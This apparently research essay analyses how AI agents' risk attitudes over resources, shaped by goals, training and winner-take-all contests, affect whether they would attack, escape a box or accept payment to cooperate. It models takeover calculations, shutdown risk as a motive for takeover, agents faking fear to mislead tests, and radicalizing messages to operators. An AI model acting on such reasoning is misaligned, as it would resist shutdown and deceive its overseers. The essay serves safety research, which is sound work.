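s = F + p(1 − F).

With a fixed cost F of 0.3, an agent with a 1 in 100 chance of winning demands 31 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for an agent with the same chance and an exponent of 2. At even odds, the agent with the fixed cost demands less, 65 per cent compared with 71. Fixed costs therefore make weak agents demand unusually large shares. Defences that reduce such an agent's chance of success can never bring its demand below F.

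But this convexity vanishes once somebody has paid the cost. If people let the agent use an existing factory, and its output is proportional to its share of the prize, the agent with a 1 in 100 chance of winning would settle for 1 per cent. The convexity also depends on the cost being large compared with the prize. If the prize could pay for a thousand factories, the utility curve is a staircase of a thousand small steps, which is almost a straight line for any gamble big enough to matter.

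### Connections and products

An agent may value links between things more than the things themselves. In the network from *Acausal trade*, where every node knows every other node's name, the agent might count each instance of a node knowing another's name as one link. A network of n nodes is then worth n(n − 1). A thousand nodes have 999,000 links, and five hundred have 249,500, about a quarter as many. Halving a small network loses an even larger share of the value, since ten nodes have 90 links and five have only 20.

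Whether this makes the agent's utility over resources convex depends on how the resources needed grow with the size of the network. If each node needs the same amount, the agent behaves much like one with an exponent of 2. But every node has to store the names of all the others, so total memory grows roughly with the square of n. If memory is the scarce resource, half of it supports about 707 nodes, which have half the links, and the agent is risk-neutral. If the agent values nodes instead of links, half of the memory gives it 71 per cent of what it wants, and it is risk-averse.

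Goals that multiply several inputs also make utility convex. Suppose an agent wants as many viewings of artworks as possible, and every viewer sees every artwork. Doubling both the artworks and the viewers quadruples the viewings. If a third input also multiplies the result, halving all three leaves only an eighth of it. Long projects can produce even higher exponents. Suppose a project has five stages, and failure at any stage ruins it. If each stage succeeds with probability x, where x is the agent's share of the prize, then the agent's utility is x⁵.

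Multiplying inputs together doesn't always make utility convex, though. If output is proportional to each input raised to the power 0.4, then an agent with x of each input gets output proportional to x^0.8 from two inputs, which is concave, and x^1.2 from three, which is mildly convex. The result also depends on which resources are in dispute. If the number of viewers is fixed and the sides are dividing only artworks, each extra artwork adds the same number of viewings, so the agent is risk-neutral about artworks.

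How a defender divides the prize can also matter. An AI that needs chips and electricity in fixed proportions gets half of its possible output from half of each, but nothing from all of the chips without any electricity. If the defender offers only one resource, a risk-neutral agent could look impossible to satisfy.

### Elimination

Some agents may want something, such as a particular virus or a competing AI design, to exist nowhere. A rival with even a small share of resources could make it and defeat the goal. If the agent is certain that every rival would do so, only controlling all the resources has any value to it.

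A less certain agent might expect rivals to make the thing about five times if they held everything, and proportionally fewer times if they held less. If those events are independent, the chance that the thing never appears is e^(−5(1 − x)), where x is the agent's share of the prize. This chance is 8 per cent when the agent holds half of the prize, and still only 61 per cent when it holds 90 per cent. Ordinary uncertainty about what rivals will do thus produces the kind of exponential utility that makes the AI in the townhouse story so dangerous, although the curve is much less steep.

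The wording of the goal matters a great deal. An agent that wants as few of these things as possible, and cares equally about each, is risk-neutral in the same situation. An agent has a reason to gamble only if it cares much more about the difference between none and some than about the difference between ten and twenty.

An elimination goal may also be easy to satisfy without handing over resources. *Acausal trade* points out that when agents have directly opposed goals, the only thing others will offer them may be not to pursue the opposed goal. If rivals could prove that they would never make the virus, the agent would have everything it wanted without owning anything, and it would lose that security by starting a war it might not win. This approach fails if the agent wants to eliminate something people won't give up, such as humanity. *Acausal trade* adds that a goal is open to extortion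 if it has a "negative side", meaning that a distant agent's actions can reduce its value. Others can then threaten to make the thing the agent hates.

### Rank and dominance

Similar-sounding goals of dominance can produce four different attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent holds a share x and its only rival holds the remaining 1 − x.

| What the agent wants | Utility | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|
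| To be ahead | 0 up to one half, then 1 | risk-seeking while behind, cautious once ahead |
| The largest possible lead | x − (1 − x) | risk-neutral |
| The largest possible multiple of the rival's holding | x/(1 − x) | risk-seeking everywhere |
| Control over every rival | 0 below 1, then 1 | risk-seeking everywhere |

An agent that only wants to be ahead of a single rival stops gambling once it has more than half of the prize. With more rivals it may need much less, since slightly more than a tenth would put it ahead if ten agents had nearly equal shares. An agent that wants the largest possible ratio between its share and its rival's never reaches such a point. At 90 per cent of the prize it has nine times as much as its rival, at 99 per cent it has 99 times as much, and the ratio has no upper limit. If it could eliminate the rival, any chance of doing so would be worth more to it than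 any share it could hold in peace.

### A reward counter

Yass's exponential agent could be a system that stores its reward in a binary counter. With b bits, the counter can hold values up to 2^b − 1, so eight bits reach 255 and sixteen reach 65,535. Half of the memory the agent wants is therefore worth almost nothing to it, and the fraction of the maximum reward it provides shrinks as the total grows. At 64 bits, half of the memory provides about one four-billionth of the maximum.

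This result depends on how the agent stores and values the number. Its utility is linear in memory if it represents reward as a row of marks, one for each bit, or if it cares about the number of digits. If the software stores reward in a fixed format, extra memory doesn't raise the maximum, and the agent needs only enough resources to protect the memory it already has. Yass says only that a reward-hacking AI could "conceivably" have exponential utility.

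### The argument from exhaustible projects

Despite this list, Yass gives a general reason to expect most agents to have concave utility. An agent does the most valuable project it can at each stage, so as it completes the best ones, additional resources go to less valuable projects.

Suppose an agent has three projects, each of which can use a third of the prize. The best yields 6 units of value, the next 3 and the last 1. With half of the prize, the agent completes the best project and half of the next, for 7.5 of a possible 10 units. An even chance of the whole prize has an expected value of 5 units. The agent would accept a guaranteed 28 per cent of the prize instead, because that is enough to get 5 units from the best project alone.

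Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, similarly concludes that risk aversion over resources follows from diverse goals "save for a narrow class of exceptions". Salamon, in a talk presenting joint work with Shulman, extends this to goals too big for the universe to satisfy. An AI that wanted far more copies of its genome than would fit might stake everything on discovering new physics, even at odds of 1 in 10^20, if success would give it room for 10^200 copies. But its ability to run physics experiments would not grow in proportion to its resources. Past a certain point, more resources would hardly improve its chances, so it would be fairly risk-averse over resources.

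The argument works whenever the agent can divide its projects, do them in any order and add up their values. Each of the convex goals breaks at least one of these conditions.

A single threshold goal is one project that the agent cannot divide. An agent with hundreds of small threshold projects can do the best ones first, so its overall utility is close to concave. Large fixed costs prevent the agent from getting the best returns first, because it has to pay for a factory, for example, before it gets anything. Returns can diminish after that. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1 and utility follows a square root beyond a fixed cost of 0.3. Half of the prize is then worth 0.53, and the agent would accept slightly less than half instead of a 50 per cent chance of the whole prize. Even with a tiny chance of winning, it would demand at least 30 per cent. Utility from Salamon's physics experiments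 could have this shape if a decisive experiment needed an enormous machine.

In networks and products, each part makes the others more useful, so the values of the parts don't just add up. Diminishing returns can weaken this effect without removing it. Suppose that each node's most useful link is worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on. In a network of a thousand nodes, half the nodes then give 45 per cent of the full value, compared with 25 per cent if all links were worth the same, so the agent is only mildly risk-seeking.

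Diminishing returns do little to make goals of elimination or total control less convex. The last rival may be the hardest to defeat, but the agent gets most or all of the value only when that rival is gone. The difficulty of the last step may make the agent's plan fail more often, but it does not make a partial victory worth more to the agent. Diminishing returns apply even less to the reward counter, because each new bit adds more than all the earlier ones combined and there is always a larger number to reach.

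Shulman's exceptions therefore include some fairly ordinary goals, but most of these are convex only over part of the range, or have exponents of around 2 or 3 that diminishing returns would reduce. The goals that remain strongly convex up to the whole prize are more specialized: gaining total control, holding the largest possible multiple of what a rival has, keeping the world completely free of something rivals would make, and raising a counter that has no upper limit.

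Having many goals doesn't always make an agent's utility concave. Suppose an agent has two goals, and each gives it utility equal to the square of the share of its resources it spends on that goal. If it splits its resources equally, it gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it spends everything on one goal, it gets 1. Yass concludes that an agent with several convex drives is hard to build, because one of them tends to outgrow the others.

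A concave drive can also make a convex one hard to notice while an agent has few resources. Suppose an agent with r units of resources has the utility √r + r²/1000, which is concave up to 25 units and convex beyond that. The agent would appear cautious in every bet that keeps its total below 25 units, but with thousands of units it would behave much like an agent with the utility r².

### The case for convexity from reinforcement learning

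The argument from exhaustible projects concerns what agents can do with resources, but training may also affect what they want. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. Yass notes that such a system finds the easy improvements first and then gains little from further progress. To keep the system searching for improvements, a designer might increase the reward for small advances at high levels of performance, which is a convex correction. If the system adopted that correction as part of its own goals, it could become a convex agent.

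In the discussion under Yass's post, one participant found a talk on industrial optimization that described increasing the reward over time to make up for easy gains running out. The participant thought this was unlikely to produce utility that rises faster than resources, because if a discovery earned 1 point today and 3 next week, the system would learn to delay it. The same participant acknowledged that growing returns to scale in industry might still turn a linear reward into convex utility over resources. According to another comment, evolutionary training could also produce a convex agent, since a tiny advantage over the previous best can bring complete victory and an agent's own goals might adapt to those stakes. But the comment also mentions a view that such strict life-or-death selection will never be very effective.

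Researchers have since built training methods close to what Yass imagined. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a language model to find record-breaking solutions to single problems. One problem was to write fast code for a graphics chip, with a reward equal to one divided by the running time. If the record is 2,000 microseconds, reaching 1,900 might take a breakthrough but raises the reward by only about 5 per cent. The researchers therefore used an objective that gives exponentially more weight to higher rewards. In one programming competition, the method produced code that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

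Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use the same idea for models that people will keep using. Their objective for each question is

J = (1/β) ln E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's possible answers and β sets the appetite for risk. This is CARA utility with its sign reversed. Near β = 0 the objective equals the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. At β = 4, an even chance of a reward of 1 or 0 is as good as a sure 0.83. For small β, the expansion in *Beyond Expectation* (2026) gives the average reward plus β/2 times its variance, so the objective pays a direct bonus for variability.

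Jiang and colleagues tested the objective on a simulated slot machine with 100 arms, each paying a fixed amount. The best arm paid 1, but they started the system near an arm that paid 0.6. Training settled on the 0.6 arm when β was 0 and found the best arm when β was 4 or more. On mathematics problems, the method made language models more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, while their accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or improved.

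### Why a risk-seeking objective need not produce a risk-seeking agent

In the slot machine experiment, training with a risk-seeking objective helped the system find the best arm. The finished system pulled that arm every time, as a risk-neutral agent with the same knowledge would. A risk-seeking objective favours a habit of gambling only if an action's results remain uncertain after the system has learned everything it can about them.

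Much of the training for reasoning models treats an answer as either right or wrong. Forethought points out that when only two rewards are possible, the best policy is to maximize the chance of the higher one, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. This training therefore neither encourages nor prevents convex utility. Forethought adds that many supposedly pass-or-fail set-ups also include penalties for length or rewards for format, which create some trade-offs, and it expects more tasks with graded rewards in future.

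A popular training algorithm, GRPO, already involves some convexity. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO comes close to maximizing arcsin(√t), where t is the model's chance of answering a question correctly. This function is concave below a chance of one half and convex above it. An extra percentage point is worth five times as much at 99 per cent accuracy as at 50 per cent, much like the correction Yass had in mind. But for any one question the model still does best by being right as often as possible, so the curve affects which questions it learns from and isn't evidence of how it would gamble with money.

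Ordinary training may even favour caution. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward penalizes variance and leads models to settle on a narrow set of low-risk options. Expected reward does not itself depend on variance, so the caution must come from the training process, in which a system keeps repeating what already works. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report the same tendency, which is why they needed a different objective.

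Designers also choose concave rewards when these suit their purpose. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) studies models that learn from human preferences and may find ways to score highly without giving better answers. It recommends a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. A version that rose slowly and then suddenly, and so was convex at the beginning, did worse early on and led to exploitation of the reward later. *CurveRL* (2026) concludes that no single utility function is best for all training, and that the choice reflects the designer's attitude to risk.

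Yass's discussion recommends looking into reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide learning. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), shaping aims to speed up learning without substantially changing which policy is best. If it works as intended, it shouldn't change which gambles the agent prefers. Squaring the final score can change them, because a sure 0.6 then earns 0.36, while an even chance of 1 or 0 earns 0.5 on average. The survey also warns that every added reward gives the system something new to exploit.

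### Which convex goals training could produce

A training score would make an agent's utility convex in money or computing power only if the agent wanted the score itself and needed resources to raise it, or if it carried a habit of gambling into situations unlike its training. The experiments with risk-seeking objectives measured performance on problems and did not test for either possibility. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method uses the model only to find one solution and does not deploy it afterward, so such a habit would have no chance to matter in deployment.

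Threshold goals seem the easiest to produce, since many training tasks end in success or failure. Most of those thresholds would be low. An agent that wants to fix a program or book a flight needs only a tiny share of the world's resources, and once it has that share, it has little to gain from a war. The danger is greater if the agent wants to be certain of success, or if the task is enormous.

Goals about outranking others are also plausible, and more worrying. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as a result better than the best one known, and training that makes systems compete with each other rewards winning directly. An agent might learn to value beating its rivals for its own sake. It would matter a great deal whether the agent wanted a narrow lead or total control, but training that rewards only the winner would reward both goals equally.

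Elimination goals could come from training an AI to avoid some harm absolutely. An AI needs no resources to obey a rule that it must never make a dangerous virus. If it instead learned that nobody must ever make one, it would have a reason to seek control over everyone who could. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in any training task where only the AI could make the virus.

Fixed costs, networks and products depend less on training, because they often come from how the world turns resources into results. An agent with a linear goal would face them in any industry with increasing returns. The doubling counter seems the least likely of these structures, because it requires an AI that seizes its reward, values the stored number without limit and can change its format. If the designer keeps rewards between 0 and 1, such an AI has no obvious reason to want a second counter.

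## How all-or-nothing conflict makes ordinary goals act convex

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and can make one from each unit of resources, does not prefer a gamble to a sure thing with the same expected payoff. But if it expects a winner-take-all war, it expects to end up with everything or nothing, so its present resources matter only through their effect on its chance of winning. It is in much the same position as the traveller who has no use for 60 because the ticket home costs 100.

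As in a lottery for the whole prize, the AI's expected utility is its chance of winning, whatever its risk exponent. So its attitude to gambles before the war depends only on how resources affect that chance.

### How resources turn into victory

Economists describe this with contest functions, which give each side's chance of winning as a function of its effort. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note their use in the study of sports, tournaments and conflict. The best-known one comes from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, in which rivals spend money to win a privilege:

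chance of winning = r^m / (r^m + s^m)

Here r is one side's resources, s is its rival's, and m measures how strongly an advantage in resources turns into success. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls such a measure the decisiveness parameter. Jia and colleagues show four different ways to derive the formula, so there are reasons to use it beyond convenience. But nobody knows what value of m would suit a conflict involving AI.

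The table gives the AI's chance of winning against a rival with resources of 1.

| AI's resources | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 | m very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 94% | 100% |

At m = 1, the first half-unit of resources raises the AI's chance of winning by 33 percentage points and the second by only 17, so returns diminish throughout. At m = 4, the first half-unit adds 6 points and the second adds 44.

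*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) shows that this formula gives increasing returns only if m is above 1, and only until the chance of winning reaches (m − 1)/2m. At m = 4 this is 37.5 per cent, which the AI reaches with 88 per cent of its rival's resources. Returns diminish after that, so the war gives the AI an S-shaped utility curve whatever its goal. The last column corresponds to Lanchester's equations, a classic model of combat in which the larger of two equally effective forces always wins.

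The effect on behaviour can be large. Suppose the AI has 0.5 units of resources, its rival has 1, and m is 4. If the AI does nothing, it has a 6 per cent chance of winning the war. It could instead stake everything on an investment that has a 38 per cent chance of leaving it with 1.32 units and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The investment has no expected profit, but it raises the AI's chance of winning to 28 per cent. Even a very cautious agent would take it if it was sure that war was coming.

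This behaviour requires m to be above 1 as well as all-or-nothing stakes. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with m above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with m below 1 "poor-rewarding". In its model, the winner collects both sides' resources. At m = 1, an AI with 0.5 units facing a rival with 1 unit has a one-in-three chance of ending up with 1.5, for an average of exactly 0.5. The contest is therefore a fair bet, and a risk-neutral AI remains risk-neutral. At m = 4, the same AI expects to end up with 0.09 units and its rival with 1.41.

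A conflict can also make a concave goal act convex when the sides split the prize. Hirshleifer points out that the formula can give a side's share of the prize as well as its chance of winning all of it. If the prize is split, m is 4 and the AI's exponent ρ is 1/2, the first half-unit of resources adds 0.24 to the AI's utility and the second adds 0.46. While the AI is weak, its utility grows roughly as r^(mρ), here r², so it is risk-seeking if mρ is above 1.

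### The argument over red paperclips

A reader of Forethought's proposal to train AIs to be risk-averse raised this problem in an online discussion in 2026. The discussion used the proposal's example of an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. Its utility is CARA in the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and each dollar can make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one.

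The reader first suggested that this AI might fear an alien species that loved red paperclips and would not negotiate. More resources would then be "exponentially valuable" to the AI within some range, because they would help it fight the aliens and destroy their paperclips. One co-author of the proposal replied that if each dollar destroys one red paperclip, the first dollar is worth the most to the AI and each later one adds about 1 per cent less than the one before, so the AI would still be risk-averse.

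The reader accepted this and offered a different argument. Suppose the universe will end up either full of red paperclips or without any, depending on who wins an all-out war. Resources are then almost worthless to the AI until victory becomes plausible, and their value rises steeply around that point. The author agreed that this would follow if winning the war were the only way to avert the catastrophe, but thought the premise unlikely. The author argued that the AI would be cautious again if it saw even a fairly small chance that its resources could make a defeat less bad.

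The contest formula supports the reader's conclusion when m is well above 1. At m = 4, increasing an agent's resources from a quarter to half of its rival's raises its chance of victory from 0.4 to 6 per cent, and increasing them to parity raises it to 50 per cent. CARA utility doesn't flatten this curve, because only two outcomes are possible. At m = 1 the conclusion fails, because the first resources add the most to the chance of victory, even in an all-out war.

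The reader's original word, "exponentially", suits another contest function. In Hirshleifer's alternative to the ratio formula, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(k(s − r)))

where k plays the role of m. Each added unit multiplies a much weaker side's chance by nearly the same factor. Such a side therefore behaves somewhat like the AI in Yass's townhouse story, but only until it approaches parity.

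### How much softening is enough

The author's reply relies on a calculation in Forethought's appendix. The AI faces a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe of 2,000 red paperclips. If it rebels, it has a 50 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe completely. If it cooperates, it has a 51 per cent chance of a payment that lets it make 394 blue paperclips, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

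Rebelling leaves a 10 per cent chance of the full catastrophe, while cooperating leaves a 9.8 per cent chance of it and a 10.2 per cent chance of a softened one. The AI cooperates because the 394 blue paperclips remove about 98 per cent of the catastrophe's disutility. This result is peculiar to CARA utility, under which a fixed payment has the same proportional effect on a catastrophe of any size.

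The example assumes that the payment always softens the catastrophe. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-ten chance that it does no good, perhaps because the victor would melt down the blue paperclips. Cooperating then leaves a 10.8 per cent chance of the full catastrophe, and the AI rebels. When the catastrophe outweighs everything else, even a generous payment keeps the peace only if

(chance of being paid) × (chance that the payment softens defeat) > chance of winning.

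If the AI is 90 per cent sure of being paid and has a 1 per cent chance of winning a war, a 1.2 per cent chance of softening defeat is enough to deter it from fighting. If it has an even chance of winning, the chance of softening defeat must be about 56 per cent. A small chance of softening defeat therefore deters an AI that is unlikely to win, but not one with a good chance of winning.

The paper's claim holds much better for small bets. A few hundred dollars would hardly affect an all-out war, so the AI would value them almost entirely for softening a defeat. It would therefore value a coin flip for $100 at about $38, as its CARA utility normally implies, even if its resources were unlikely to soften a defeat. But the same AI would start a war with a 10 per cent chance of success if it thought its resources had only a 5 per cent chance of softening defeat, and tests with small sums would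 not reveal this.

How likely softening is depends on what the AI values. If it cares about every blue paperclip that ever exists, those it makes before the war count even if the victor later destroys them, so it can soften defeat by spending its money early. If it cares only about the final state of the universe, the victor can undo everything. The case for optimism is more convincing for the first kind of AI.

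### What a settlement changes

A credible settlement removes the convexity that comes from a conflict, because the agent can then use its resources for something other than winning. It does not remove any convexity in the agent's goal itself.

Suppose two sides divide the prize and an AI believes the settlement will hold with some probability. If it holds, the AI keeps its share. If it fails, the sides fight a war with m = 4, each using its share as its fighting strength, and the winner takes everything. The table shows the guaranteed share that the AI considers as good as a 50% chance of half the prize and a 50% chance of nothing.

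| Chance that the settlement holds | Exponent 1/2 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

When war is certain, all three agents want the gamble equally. As their trust in the settlement grows, the risk-neutral agent's demand falls to 0.25, the average value of the gamble, and the concave agent's demand falls below that. The convex agent, with an exponent of 2, still demands 0.35 even when the peace is certain to last.

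The same difference appears in the decision to attack. A risk-neutral AI that is sure of keeping 0.4 of the prize attacks only if its chance of winning is above 40 per cent, and at m = 4 its share gives it only a 16 per cent chance. An AI with the same share and an exponent of 5 attacks if its chance is above about 1 per cent.

The risk of being shut down can make even an AI with a linear goal attack. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, an AI earns a reward of r in each period until people shut it down, and it can remove the risk of shutdown by taking over. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in each period and a discount factor of 0.99, cooperation is worth about 50r and takeover is worth 99r, minus any losses from the takeover itself. If people would never shut the AI down, cooperation would be worth 100r, and takeover would leave the AI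 worse off even without those losses.

The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, it would attempt a free takeover only with at least a 51 per cent chance of success. Guaranteeing the AI a shutdown risk of only 0.1 per cent per period would raise that threshold to 92 per cent. But people would give up much of their power to stop the AI, and an AI with a strongly convex goal might accept the guarantee and still attack.

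A decisive contest also makes a settlement harder to keep, because small concessions shift a lot of power. At m = 4, a side that gives up 0.05 of the prize from an even split reduces its chance of winning from 50 to 31 per cent. This is also a problem for the gradual lottery described earlier, which assumed that each side's chance of winning equals its stake. A side with a stake of 0.6 would have an 84 per cent chance of winning. With a war cost of 0.2, fighting would be worth 0.64 to it, more than the 0.6 it could expect from continuing the draws.

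### Making the conflict less decisive

Even if nobody can guarantee a settlement, the sides may be able to make a war less decisive. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer studies rivals who seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Such an order lasts only if returns to fighting diminish strongly and every side has enough income to survive.

Strong defences help if they protect whichever side is under attack. Giving one side more weapons moves the steep part of the curve without lowering m, so the other side has to acquire more before it has a plausible chance of victory, and it may race to do so.

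Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to fit open battlefields with full information, and the difference formula to fit conflicts with "sanctuaries and refuges", poor information and a victor who tires or gets distracted. Under the ratio formula, total disarmament is never stable, because even the smallest force wins everything against an unarmed opponent. Under the difference formula, if each unit of effort costs 1, neither side gains by arming alone as long as k times the value of the prize is at most 4. With k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100, both can stay unarmed and expect 50 each. A larger prize requires a smaller k, so disarmament is harder to sustain if the prize is control of the world.

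A weaker side may also give up without losing everything. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66 on the contest, and the second spends nothing but still keeps about 7 per cent of the prize.

Guarantees to the loser reduce the temptation to attack, even though they don't change the shape of the contest curve. Suppose the loser of a war always keeps a fifth of the prize. For the risk-neutral side with a stake of 0.6, fighting is now worth 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.2, or about 0.5, so it prefers to keep its 0.6. The author's reply about red paperclips depends on resources softening a defeat, and a guarantee makes that more likely. The guarantee is more reliable if it rests on a sanctuary the victor cannot reach than if it rests on the victor's promise.

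Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that long time horizons can lead rivals to fight instead of settling. One reason appears in the shutdown model, where an AI that cared only half as much about each period as about the one before would have nothing to gain from a takeover.

### Telling the two apart

A defender needs to know where an agent's convexity comes from, because making war less decisive can lead some agents to attack. Suppose an AI holds a third of the prize and has a utility exponent of 2, so that it attacks if its chance of winning is above 11 per cent. When the decisiveness of war, m, is 4, its chance is 6 per cent and it stays peaceful. Reducing m to 1 raises its chance to 33 per cent, and it attacks. A risk-neutral AI with the same share would not attack in either case if war had any cost.

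The most direct test is to offer the agent the same gambles with and without a secure settlement. Only an agent whose convexity comes from the conflict should stop seeking risk when the settlement is secure. The test works only if the agent believes the settlement is secure, because an agent with a linear goal that doubts this would look convex in both conditions.

Another clue is which resources the agent gambles for. A conflict makes weapons, computing power and money more valuable near parity, but not resources that the agent can't use to fight, such as a trust fund that pays out only after the war. An agent with a linear goal should be risk-neutral about the fund if it will receive the money whoever wins. An agent with a convex goal will gamble with the fund too, if it can use the money to advance that goal.

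The steep part of the curve should also move with the rival's strength. At m = 4, an agent in a conflict has increasing returns up to 0.88 units if its rival has 1 unit, and up to 1.76 if its rival has 2. By contrast, if the agent needs a fixed amount of energy to launch a probe, its threshold stays the same when the rival grows.

In the most decisive contests, the best choice depends on what the rival does. Dekel and Scotchmer add a third option to the sure score of 1 and the gamble on 2.5 described earlier. It has the same average score, but pays 1.5 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. Against a single rival, the new option usually beats the sure score, the sure score usually beats the gamble on 2.5, and the gamble on 2.5 beats the new option five times out of nine. An agent that wants only to win should therefore play safe against some rivals and gamble against others, whereas a general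 taste for risk would not depend on the opponent.

None of these signs is conclusive, since an agent that knows about the tests could imitate the pattern it wants observers to see. An agent with a convex goal has a reason to claim that it is only afraid, because people might then give up their power to shut it down. But if people wrongly decide that a frightened agent can never be satisfied and refuse to settle with it, they leave it in the conflict that makes it gamble.

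## The view that convex agents will be rare or can be trained otherwise

A more hopeful view is that people will seldom need lotteries, threats or fixed shares to deal with a convex agent that already has some power. Convex agents might gamble away their resources before becoming powerful, or developers might train AIs to be cautious with resources whatever their goals.

### Ruin by repeated gambling

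A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* argues that a convex AI will keep playing lotteries and, more than 99.9999 per cent of the time, lose everything, and that a smarter one will lose it faster. An agent that repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin flip, double or nothing, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten flips and about a one in a million chance of surviving twenty. If its utility is the square of its resources, it will keep betting anyway, because a win quadruples its utility and so each flip doubles its expected utility.

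Repeated gambling makes powerful convex agents rare, but it reduces their combined resources on average only if the odds are against them. If 1,024 such agents start with one unit each and make ten fair double-or-nothing bets, on average one ends up with 1,024 units and the rest with nothing. An agent with an exponent of 2, however, will play double or nothing at any chance of winning above 25 per cent. At a 30 per cent chance, about six agents in a million survive ten bets, and the group's average holding falls to 0.6 per cent of its starting level. The argument is therefore most convincing when only unfavourable bets are available.

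It also assumes a long series of bets. Another commenter points out that an agent usually needs someone to bet against, so it can stop once it has won everything. An agent that starts with a thousandth of the prize needs about ten doublings to win it all, while one that starts with a quarter needs only two. If the bets are fair, an agent's chance of winning the whole prize equals its starting share. An agent with a threshold goal can stop even sooner.

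A takeover attempt could also replace the whole series with one gamble. If ten AIs each make one attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success, nine fail on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. Failed attempts can also be disastrous, as in the townhouse story.

A convex agent doesn't have to take the first gamble it sees. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of winning everything now and expects a 50 per cent chance next year. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it should wait if its chance of surviving the year is above 20 per cent. Convex agents will risk ruin early only if they are impatient or expect to lose their chance by waiting.

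Yass thinks some convex AIs would be impatient. The townhouse story leaves out the stage at which the AI had to get off the Earth. Because the universe is expanding, every day of delay puts a few more stars out of reach, so an AI that wanted everything would look for ways to risk everything to leave a second sooner. It might send its operators feverish messages meant to radicalize them, and 99 per cent of the time they would only find the messages creepy, which would at least warn developers. Yass still doubts that the argument is general enough for people to stop preparing for convex AIs, but adds that chances to gain a great deal by risking everything may be uncommon. For example, an AI with many copies of itself would find it hard to risk even its own existence.

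### From cheap satisfaction to risk aversion

The idea of designing AIs to be cautious about conflict is older than today's systems. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with almost any goal would try to acquire resources. Shulman (2010) replied in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that this is less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so. A lower chance of success gives the AI less reason to fight rather than cooperate. Shulman suggested building systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

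A year later Shulman presented risk aversion as an answer to a "bootstrap problem": early AIs may lack the concepts designers need to specify what they want. But if people securely control resources that the AI needs, it has a reason to comply with their requests whatever its exact goal, so designers could choose a goal that is easy to engineer. This fails if the AI can seize the resources. When the AI is unsure whether it would succeed, risk aversion helps, and designers could deliberately strengthen that aversion.

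Salamon, presenting the joint work, imagined a young AI in a box that has an 80 per cent chance of taking over the universe if it tries to escape. If it fails, people shut it down, and if it cooperates, they give it a reward. An AI with ordinary risk aversion would still require a large reward to cooperate. With a utility exponent of 1/2, it would require at least 64 per cent of the universe, even if it were certain that people would pay. With an exponent of 1/10, it would require 11 per cent. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar would accept $161.

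Salamon saw two main limits to the scheme. First, people might break their promises, or society might be too unstable to keep them, although small promises that can be kept quickly are easier to trust. Second, the scheme works only for moderately powerful AIs, whose chance of escaping is lower than the chance that people will keep their promises. Salamon also considered an AI that cares too much about the next second's reward to plan an escape, but such an AI might tamper with its clock. The talk recommended investigating these ideas but not risking humanity on them.

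In *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, Davidson (2023) proposed that developers promise to compensate misaligned AIs (those with goals their developers did not intend) for cooperating when betraying people would have helped AIs take over. Developers would pay much later, after AI had transformed the economy, when checking an AI's past conduct and rewarding it lavishly would both be cheap.

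### What a cautious AI would charge

In June 2026 Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill combined these ideas in Forethought's proposal to train AIs to be risk-averse. They recommend CARA utility over wealth, including the present value of future payments. Suppose an AI believes that a takeover would succeed with probability p and that people will keep a promise to pay it with probability q. A failed takeover leaves it with nothing, and a successful one brings so much wealth that its utility is practically 1. It prefers a payment of x dollars to an attempt if

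q(1 − e^(−αx)) > p, or x > (1/α) ln(q/(q − p)).

With α = 0.01, p = 0.5 and q = 0.51, the payment must exceed about $393, and Forethought uses $394. A risk-neutral AI would want more than half of the universe even with full trust, and 98 per cent if its trust were only 51 per cent.

| Chance of takeover | Trust in the promise | Payment to the CARA agent | Share for a risk-neutral agent | Share at exponent 2 |
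|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | $2 | 2% | 14% |
| 50% | 51% | $393 | 98% | 99% |
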